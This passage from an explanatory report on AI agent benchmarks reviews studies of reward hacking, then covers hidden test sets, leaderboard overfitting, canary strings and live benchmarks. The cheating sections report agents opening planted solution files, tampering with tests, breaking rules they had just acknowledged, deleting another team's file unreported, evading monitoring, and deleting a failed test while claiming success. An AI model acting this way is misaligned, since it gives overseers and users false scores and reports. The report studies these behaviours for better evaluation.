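Experimenters can use a log to determine what an agent accessed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes the general method. The experimenter decides in advance which actions count as hacks, then wraps the environment in software that every action must pass through, so a program can detect each hack without a judge. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied this method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They put the reference solution and the tests in an `admin` folder that the agent could reach, and a monitor recorded any access to them.

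The experiment tested five models under five sets of instructions in 2,225 runs. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened a planted file.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid any vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Don't access solution or test files" | "Don't read `admin`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
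| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic condition, because evaluators can't name a flaw they don't know about. That warning roughly halved how often four of the models opened the files, while a ban on the specific files nearly eliminated the behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often after the vague warning than without it, but the 12-point rise could be chance, because each condition had fewer than 90 runs. Similarly, a model with no cases in 89 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%.

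A log entry shows that the agent opened the file, but not that it knew it shouldn't. The note in the folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. GLM-5.2, told not to read the contents of `admin`, reasoned that running the scripts might still be allowed. The measure counts both as reward hacking. Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the measure misses any shortcut outside the folder, but this is only correct if every access they counted was cheating.

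### One set of models, three very different rates

Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on 100 samples each from the two older benchmarks.

| Test | What counts as cheating | Range for the same four models |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | 78% to 100% |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, vague warning | Opening a planted solution or test file | 12% to 25% |
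| EvilGenie | Hard-coding answers or tampering with tests | At most 2% |

One reason for the spread is that agents have more cause to cheat when they can't do the task. Suppose an agent honestly solves a share *s* of the tasks, never cheats on those, and cheats on a share *c* of the rest:

cheating rate = (1 − *s*) × *c*

If *c* is 0.5, the agent cheats on half the tasks it cannot solve. That is 10% of all tasks in a benchmark where it can solve 80%, 1% where it can solve 98%, and 50% where the tasks are impossible and *s* is zero. A model's cheating rate on a fixed benchmark can therefore fall because the model has become better at the tasks, even if it is just as likely to cheat on those it cannot solve. Gabor and colleagues saw lower rates in Anthropic's newer reasoning models and acknowledged that the cheating might only have moved to harder problems.

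Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the models rank differently on the two benchmarks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. Opening a labelled answer file and writing code to satisfy a wrong test are different behaviours, and a model can be prone to one but not the other. A cheating rate from one design therefore can't be converted into a rate for another. Even within a design, two rates are comparable only if the prompts match, as GPT-5's range of 1% to 92% across prompts shows.

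### Telling agents not to cheat

The AI security company Dreadnode tested the effect of prompts on a wider range of models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. The tasks come from public hacking contests held between 2022 and 2024, so solutions to many of them are online, and the agents could search the web. Unlike some other experiments, this one had nothing planted in the tasks to reveal cheating, so judges had to identify it.

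Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. The first did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the secret string from the test's files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that the evaluators were monitoring for them and would fail any agent that took one.

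That produced 1,518 traces. A model judge read each one, and a program searched for suspicious patterns the judge had missed. The judge then reconsidered any disagreements, and a person settled those that remained. The team left out Grok 4.20's 23 runs with the standard prompt, most of which had ended almost immediately.

| Measure | No instruction | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
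| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate (passes with no sign of cheating) | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

Without an anti-cheating instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point difference between the pass rate and the solve rate to cheating. They describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold, since only 2 of its 10 passes were free of cheating.

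The other columns suggest that cheating had a smaller effect on scores. Among the 21 models with results for both of the first two prompts, total passes barely changed, from 205 to 204, while clean passes rose from 130 to 174, so most of the cheating had been unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, 8 of them clean, to 20 clean passes, and GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9. If 174 is a fair estimate of what these 21 models could solve without cheating, cheating had added about 6 points to their average score rather than 15. The solve rate of 26.1% counts every pass with a sign of cheating as a failure, so it understates ability, as METR's strictest counting rule can.

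Even the clean passes may include some solutions that models remembered from training. The first column counts behaviour that nobody had forbidden, including searches that named the contest but found nothing useful. This helps explain why the rates are much higher than in CAISI's review of Cybench logs, which counted only successful cheating.

The full paper doesn't support the claim in Kouremetis's (2026) blog summary of the same title that the prompts increased cheating in four models. The paper estimates that two runs of the same model on the 23 tasks can differ by about four passes by chance alone, and cheated passes rose by no more than two. Cheating attempts rose most for Gemini 3 Flash, from 7 tasks to 16 with the standard prompt. That rise coincided with unusually long sessions and was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The same model made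 no attempts with the severe prompt.

The evidence that prompts change how agents cheat is somewhat better. Between the first prompt and the severe one, runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents probed the test's files and settings rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not probed these before began to do so. In seven severe-prompt runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Prompts take almost no effort to add and clearly help, but an evaluator who relies on them still has to check the traces.

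### Low rates in the newest models

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 more recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, and that the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each.

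Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than most. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. That is a serious failure in an assistant, but it has little to do with inflated benchmark scores. The average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%.

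An optimistic reading of these results is that better training will largely solve the problem. The tasks alone can't explain the differences between models, since all the models faced the same ones. Greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to more cheating, either. Dreadnode found no systematic relationship between a model's solve rate and how often it tried to cheat, and two of OpenAI's newest models have some of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table.

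The pessimistic view is that low rates of cheating through familiar shortcuts are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. We would expect this pattern if *s* had risen and *c* had changed less. The planted-file results also support the pessimistic view, because models that reliably obeyed a ban on named files still opened them in 12% to 25% of runs when the warning was general.

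Seeing other agents cheat can also lead a model to cheat, which a test that runs each agent by itself can't reveal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when the cheat was labelled "accepted". Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

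The pessimists have the better case for now. Training has clearly made some models cheat less on ordinary tasks, and a benchmark run with those models probably needs fewer corrections. But cheating increased in all the experiments that made the tasks harder, made the warnings vaguer or put the models in worse company. Most of these experiments used models older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newest training may have narrowed the difference between ordinary tasks and these conditions. A low score on Gray Swan's scenarios isn't enough to establish that, so an evaluator would have to repeat the harder experiments with the newer models.

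### How realistic the opportunities are

Every task in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench has a planted answer that the agent can reach. Ordinary benchmarks vary in how easy they are to cheat on, and in the audit by Zeng and colleagues, models told to cheat found a way on only 22% of the tasks. Leaked solutions are a realistic flaw, since the SWE-Bench Pro containers did include the fixes, but the planted answers are easier to notice. An agent that lists its files will see a folder called `admin`, whereas it will find a fix in a project's history only if it thinks to search there.

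The impossible tasks also exaggerate a fault found in real benchmarks. OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench found many tests that required something the issue didn't mention, and EvilGenie's nine faulty problems came unmodified from LiveCodeBench. But an agent can make an honest guess at an unstated function name, whereas no honest solution will pass a test that treats 7 as not prime. An agent that games impossible tests might therefore handle underspecified ones honestly.

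Another weakness of published traps is that future models may learn to recognise them. Roth and colleagues released all their environments and traces, which lets others check the work but also makes the material available as training data. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private for this reason, but this makes its results harder to check.

Agents seem to misbehave less often in real use than the experiments might suggest, though the measures differ here too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and misrepresenting their success in about another 2%. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These sessions offered fewer chances to copy a solution, because users rarely leave an answer key in the project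 folder, but they also had no grader that could catch the false report.

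## Theory and practice of hidden test sets

Hidden test sets protect a benchmark the way Gray Swan's private scenarios do. Developers can't train a model or tune a harness on tasks they haven't seen, and an agent can't find solutions to them online. But hiding the tasks doesn't fix a weak grader. An agent that can forge test results on public tasks can usually forge them on hidden ones too.

The protection also weakens with use, because every score reveals something about the hidden tasks. A score out of 500 can take 501 values, so it conveys at most about 9 bits, the equivalent of nine yes-or-no answers. A list of which tasks passed conveys up to 500 bits. If a developer keeps every change that raises the score and drops those that lower it, the system will gradually come to fit those particular 500 tasks even if the developer never meant to cheat, a problem called adaptive overfitting.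 *SWE-rebench* (2025) raises this concern for agents, because teams often develop and tune their harnesses on parts of SWE-bench itself.

### How exact scores leak the answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyzes how much damage repeated scoring can do in a contest with *n* hidden yes-or-no answers, where a competitor submits *k* answer sheets and learns the exact score of each.

Even a competitor who knows nothing can make progress. Sheets filled in at random get about half the answers right, but some do slightly better by luck. Those sheets agree with the hidden answers a little more often than chance, and a majority vote among them adds up their small advantages. As the number of sheets grows, the combined advantage grows in proportion to *k*, while the random disagreement between sheets grows only in proportion to √*k*. The final sheet's score is therefore too high by an amount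 of order

√(*k*/*n*)

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 submissions, a rough calculation gives the final sheet a score of about 57%, although it would get only 50% on new questions. Rounding the published scores is little help. The result still holds if the organisers round to the nearest 1/√*n*, which is about 1.6 percentage points in this example.

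Choosing later submissions based on earlier scores causes the damage. If the competitor had fixed all *k* submissions in advance, the largest error would be of order √(log *k*/*n*). For 400 submissions, √*k* is 20 and √(log *k*) is about 2.4.

### The Ladder leaderboard

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the competitor's previous best. Let *R* be the score now on display, *S* the new submission's score on the hidden items, and *η* the smallest improvement that counts:

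- If *S* > *R* + *η*, display *S*, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
- Otherwise, keep displaying *R*.

Scores run from 0 to 1, so the display can change only about 1/*η* times, however many submissions there are. That limits how much a competitor can learn. A smaller *η* tracks real progress more closely but leaks more information. With the best compromise between the two, the leaderboard's error is, with high probability, at most of order

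(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

The error here is the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score and the true score of the best submission so far. The bound now depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. If the test set has 4,000 items and the unstated constants equal 1, going from 400 submissions to 10,000 raises the Ladder's bound from 0.15 to 0.16, while √(*k*/*n*) rises from 0.32 to 1.6, which is more than the full range of possible scores. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log *k*/*n*).

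The guarantee is much weaker for agent benchmarks, which have few tasks. With 500 tasks and 100 submissions, the same formula gives a bound of 28 percentage points. Actual errors would probably be far smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, but a bound that wide has little practical use.

A second version of the Ladder sets the threshold automatically, at *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. If two versions of an agent get different results on 10% of 500 tasks, the threshold is about 1.4 points, or 7 tasks. A leaderboard with this rule would not count the half-point gap between the leading models on Steel.dev's list as an improvement.

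Competitors can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of for each team, so the organisers don't need to know who owns which account.

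### Overfitting in real contests

Contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, are a good way to check how much overfitting happens in practice. Kaggle divides each hidden test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but their scores on the private part decide the winner. If they overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

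*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000, and found little overfitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. But the gaps between the scores were larger than an idealised model of chance predicts, especially for the best submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred.

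Among the 34 contests scored on accuracy, five had noticeably larger gaps between public and private scores, and all five had unusual test sets. One had split its data unevenly. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation for such results. Competitors who use the test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Kaggle's prizes also depend on the private scores, so competitors who overfit to the public part mostly hurt themselves. AI developers can benefit from overfitting, because many benchmarks have only one set of tasks and an inflated score on it is good publicity.

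Agent benchmarks also have far fewer than 10,000 items, but they are harder to reverse-engineer than Blum and Hardt's contest. A competitor who learns that a yes-or-no answer is wrong knows the right one, whereas a failed patch reveals very little about the correct one. For agents, the bigger risk is probably that a developer tries many versions and publishes the one that scored best by luck.

### Reporting the best of several variants

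Suppose an agent truly solves 70% of tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark has 500 such tasks. The standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and their errors are independent, the best will score about 3 points too high on average. The table gives the expected inflation, in percentage points, for other cases with the same true rate.

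| Equal variants tested | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because all the variants attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the inflation. Variants also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead may be real. If their true abilities vary as much as the random errors do, about half of the lead is real.

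This kind of selection caused a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Arena began as a test of chatbots rather than agents, but it resembles a hidden test set because developers can't know what visitors will ask.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many model variants privately and published the score of only one. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. The paper discloses that several members of the team work for Cohere,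 which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their ratings was only noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that sees both ratings can publish the higher one.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to use as evidence because their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, argues that the result depends entirely on how widely the simulation assumes the variants differ. It adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences in quality, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's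 job. LMArena estimates the gain from luck alone at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

The experiment with identical copies suggests a figure between these. The copies' ratings had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is 10 or 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 20 points by luck. On the usual rating scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. That is a small difference in quality, but it is enough to overtake several models when four of them are within 17 points of each other.

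Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, instead still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately. If a company then releases one of those variants, Arena marks the variant's score as preliminary until the public version has collected enough new votes. An earlier LMArena policy marked scores as preliminary only when more than ten models had been tested in parallel.

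New votes work well against selection by luck, because a variant that was lucky the first time is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. But companies that test privately also collect users' prompts and can train on them, and new votes don't remove that advantage. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a model, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ.

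If a benchmark has fixed tasks and no stream of new votes, its organisers can run the chosen variant once on tasks that weren't used to choose it, as Kaggle does with its private scores. In some paid contests, the organisers go further and write the final tests after entries close.

### Public and private sets

Many benchmarks now combine public tasks with private ones. Scale Labs divided SWE-Bench Pro into 731 public tasks, 276 "commercial" tasks from startups' private code, and 858 held-out tasks for checking later whether models had overfitted to the public set.

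Models scored much lower on the commercial tasks. In the original 2025 tests, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Contamination of the public tasks could explain part of the gap, but the startups' code may simply be harder to work with, and Scale Labs emphasises this difficulty. The held-out tasks would make a fairer comparison because they resemble the public ones, although they too come from different projects. Even then, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 5 points between sets of these sizes.

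*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. Experts wrote the tasks from scratch, so no public fixes exist, and the builders compared the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets to catch accidental overlap.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, divides its tests into public, semi-private and fully private sets. Its latest benchmark puts an agent in an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions, and the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. The foundation uses the semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, which exposes those games to the models' developers, and saves the fully private ones for its prize contest. The previous version had a similar division, with 120 semi-private and 120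 private puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Keeping test puzzles hidden does not stop developers from training models on similar ones. A developer can generate huge numbers of puzzles similar to the public ones, have a model solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms. If the hidden puzzles are of the same kind, the model will be well prepared for them without having seen any. The foundation believes this happened with its older puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the correct colours for the numbers in the puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor which colour each number stood for.

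For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones. An experiment supports that decision. Researchers built harnesses after seeing only three of the public games, and the foundation tried them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Public scores are even easier to inflate. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

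When the sets are made different, a gap between public and private scores no longer measures overfitting. The foundation's April paper calls the public games easier than the private ones. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, its current testing policy, calls them harder than the semi-private ones. The foundation accepts an outside entry's score if the two results are within 15 points of each other, compared with 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, whose sets are closer in difficulty. It also watches for the gap narrowing over time, which could mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap will also narrow when models approach full marks on both sets.

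### Canary strings and encrypted answers

Builders who publish their tasks can still try to keep them out of training data. One method is a canary string, a long random code that the builder puts in every file of the benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can also ask a finished model to complete the code. If it can, it was probably trained on text that included the code.

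Canary strings depend on developers' cooperation, and a filter that searches for them will miss a task posted without the string or a blog post that describes the solution. They would also do little to protect a benchmark like SWE-bench, because the original bug reports and fixes are on GitHub without the string. A model that can't complete the string may still have seen the tasks in unmarked copies.

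Organisers can also encrypt the answers they publish, which keeps readable copies out of search results and most training data. But if the key is public too, encryption prevents only accidental exposure. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, decoded BrowseComp's answers. Answers are safer if the organisers keep the key, or the answers themselves, on a computer that the agent can't reach.

### Supervised tests and delayed disclosure

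*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests more like supervised exams. Its system, PeerBench, is designed to keep tests secret while they are in use and let outsiders check them afterwards.

In PeerBench, a contributor first writes a test with a scoring program and registers a cryptographic hash of both. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that doesn't reveal its contents but changes if the file does, so the contributor can't secretly replace questions after seeing the results. Every registered model then takes the test once. At least three reviewers see a small random part of the test, check that part against the hash, and rate its quality, which determines how much the test counts. PeerBench then publishes everything, including the models' answers, and retires the test so that it never counts towards a new score. Contributors and reviewers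 also pay a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct.

The hash proves that the test didn't change, but a contributor could still have shown the questions to a friendly company beforehand. Wohnig and colleagues rely on suspicious differences between tests, and the threat of losing the deposit, to discourage such leaks.

Their prototype also falls short of the sealed environment they recommend. It sends questions to models running on the developers' own systems, so a company can learn from one model's test before it submits the next. PeerBench therefore treats a new model's score as preliminary until every test already in use when the model arrived has been retired. Wohnig and colleagues say the fairest arrangement would be to write the tests before the models come out, test all the models at the same time, and never use the questions again. But developers would have to wait for the next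 session, and models from different sessions would be hard to compare.

### The costs of secrecy

Faults in hidden tasks are hard for outsiders to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks only because it could read them, and Dan and colleagues repaired only those tasks. The 858 held-out tasks came from the same production process, so many probably have similar faults.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring rules private, but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They cite the SAT, the American college admission exam, whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Publishing this information would let outsiders judge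 whether a benchmark measures something worthwhile, but it wouldn't have exposed a hidden test that requires two spaces where the instructions ask for one.

Secrecy also requires people to trust whoever holds the tasks. That is harder when the holder sells services to the companies it ranks, as Scale AI does, or competes with them, as Cursor does. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts donations from AI companies, but it discloses them and says donors get no special access to its private tasks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. An outside panel of academics reviews the foundation's methods, but not every result.

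Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer. Truong and colleagues note that this makes AI tests harder to keep secret than human exams, because people forget most of the questions, while a company can store them all. The ARC Prize Foundation requires developers to agree not to retain its data, and it turns off web search during tests so that a model can't leak a task in a search query. The foundation still expects some leakage over time.

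Testing an agent reveals more of a hidden test set to the developer than testing a chatbot, because everything the agent reads during a run, including the project's code and error messages, passes through the developer's systems. Organisers can limit this by keeping the final tests out of the run and grading the work afterwards on their own computers. The developer then sees the task but not the tests, though its engineers could still work out a solution later and train the next model on it. That gives organisers another reason to retire tasks after use. They can then publish the old tasks for outsiders to check, but they need a steady supply of new ones.

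## Benchmarks that keep adding new tasks

Live benchmarks keep adding tasks because a model can't have learned the answer to a task that didn't exist when its training data ended. Organisers record when each task first appeared and treat only those newer than the model's training data as clean. Developers don't always disclose when that data ended, so some organisers use the model's release date instead. This can exclude clean tasks, since training data usually ends some months before release, but outsiders can check the date.

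LiveCodeBench brought the idea to programming tests in 2024 by taking its problems from contests, which publish each problem on a known day. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) wanted the same protection for tasks like SWE-bench's, where the agent has to repair a large project. These tasks take far more work to prepare, because someone has to get an old version of the project running before its tests can be used. Zhang and colleagues report that 68 expert annotators took about a year to prepare the 1,632 tasks in an earlier benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench.

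### How SWE-bench-Live builds its tasks

SWE-bench-Live, from researchers at Microsoft and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, automates this work. The pipeline starts with Python projects on GitHub that have more than 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. In April 2025 there were 8,577, and filters for activity, programming language and licence left 2,609. A script then collected issues opened since January 2024 and resolved by a pull request that also changed the project's tests.

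Next, a system called RepoLaunch builds a working environment for each task. An agent reads the project's installation notes, chooses a suitable starting container, installs the software, and uses the error messages to correct its mistakes. A second agent works out how to run the tests and sends any failures back to the first. Once the tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container so every later evaluation starts from the same state.

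Old projects often break because they list a library without specifying a version, and the current version no longer works with them. RepoLaunch therefore hides every library version newer than the task's code.

Finally, the pipeline applies the same filter as SWE-bench, keeping a task only if the maintainers' fix makes at least one test change from fail to pass. It also runs the tests several times and removes tasks with inconsistent results. These checks can't catch vague issues or tests that reject other correct fixes, which OpenAI needed human reviewers to find in SWE-bench.

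SWE-bench-Live (2025) announced a plan for monthly updates. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, and by June 2025 the set had grown to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects. Zhang and colleagues also made a fixed "Lite" subset of 300 tasks, with 50 from each month between October 2024 and March 2025. The project's website ranks systems on Lite, which keeps their scores comparable and the tests affordable. But a fixed subset becomes outdated like any static benchmark, and every model released in 2026 came out at least nine months after the newest Lite task.

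### SWE-rebench and its dated windows

SWE-rebench, from the cloud computing company Nebius, works on a larger scale. Its builders started with about 450,000 pull requests and filtered them down to 153,400 candidates. A language model wrote up to three installation recipes for each task and revised them when they failed. This is cheaper than having an agent explore each project, but it produced a working recipe for only 31% of projects. *SWE-rebench* reports a final set of 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. Most of the tasks were meant for training agents, and the original leaderboard used 294. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a later collection of 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

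To judge the quality of so many tasks, Nebius trained a model on the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified, but the model was not very accurate. Its judgment of whether the issue was clear matched the human label for 79% of 413 test examples. About 80% of those examples had the same label, so always giving that label would have done as well. Its judgment of whether the tests were fair was right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

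For the SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026), Nebius runs each model itself, five times per task, mostly in one standard harness. It also tests some complete products, such as Claude Code, for reference. Visitors can choose a start and end date and see the results for tasks from that period. The site marks a result in red if any of the tasks are older than the model's release. If Nebius hasn't run a model on tasks from the whole period, the site lists the model without a score.

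The red mark is only a warning. GPT-5.4 came out in early March 2026, after all the February tasks, but its training data probably ended before most of them appeared. New models almost always have this problem at first, because the release-date rule counts a task as clean only if it appeared after the model's release.

### The same models on old and new tasks

Both teams found that models scored lower on new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. The first row uses the OpenHands harness for both tests, and the other rows use Nebius's harness.

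| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | New tasks (%) | Source of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2 | 19.3 | SWE-bench-Live |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7 | 21.3 | SWE-rebench |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2 | 21.9 | SWE-rebench |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 | SWE-rebench |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 | SWE-rebench |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3 | 9.3 | SWE-rebench |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8 | 5.3 | SWE-rebench |
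| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9 | 3.2 | SWE-rebench |

The newer DeepSeek model beat the older one by 4.5 points on Verified but scored 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. The newer model may have learned more of Verified's answers, but a real improvement could also easily have gone undetected on the new tasks. If its lead had shrunk in proportion to the lower scores there, it would have been only 2.8 points. Run-to-run variation alone gives the measured difference between the models a standard error of about 1.7 points, and having only about 100 new tasks adds more uncertainty.

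### Explanations other than contamination

The lower scores on new tasks don't by themselves show how much contamination had raised scores on the old tasks, because the two sets of tasks differ in several other ways.

The biggest difference between the live benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified is probably curation. The live benchmarks kept many tasks that human reviewers would have rejected. When OpenAI screened out such tasks from SWE-bench to make Verified, GPT-4o's score roughly doubled, even though the remaining tasks came from the same projects and period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on Verified was 2.2 times its score on SWE-bench-Live, so curation could account for most of that gap.

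The choice of projects seems to matter less. SWE-bench-Live includes 216 tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench, and Claude solved 23.0% of these, compared with 18.9% of the rest. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that agents have overfitted to SWE-bench. But with only 216 tasks in the smaller group, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points and could be chance. The shared projects are larger, though, and agents generally did worse on large projects, which makes the difference slightly more suggestive. Even so, an agent may do better on Django because it was trained on a lot of Django code, rather than because it memorised a fix.

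Difficulty also varies with the size of the fix. Claude solved 48% of tasks where the maintainers changed fewer than five lines in one file. It solved fewer than 10% of tasks where they changed at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none where they changed seven or more files. A new batch with a few more large fixes would produce lower scores even if no model had seen any of the old tasks.

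A fairer test compares older and newer tasks from the same pipeline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from early 2024 but few, if any, from the first quarter of 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that its success rate stayed fairly stable across tasks from that period. This suggests that having a fix somewhere in a project's public history doesn't help a model much. The result doesn't rule out contamination in Verified, whose tasks and answers people have copied and discussed far more widely. OpenAI found that models can sometimes reproduce Verified's fixes from memory.

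Even tasks from one pipeline may get harder or easier over time. A comparison with a second model can correct for this. Suppose model A could have seen the old tasks but not the new ones, while model B's training data ended before either batch. The part of A's drop that B doesn't share is

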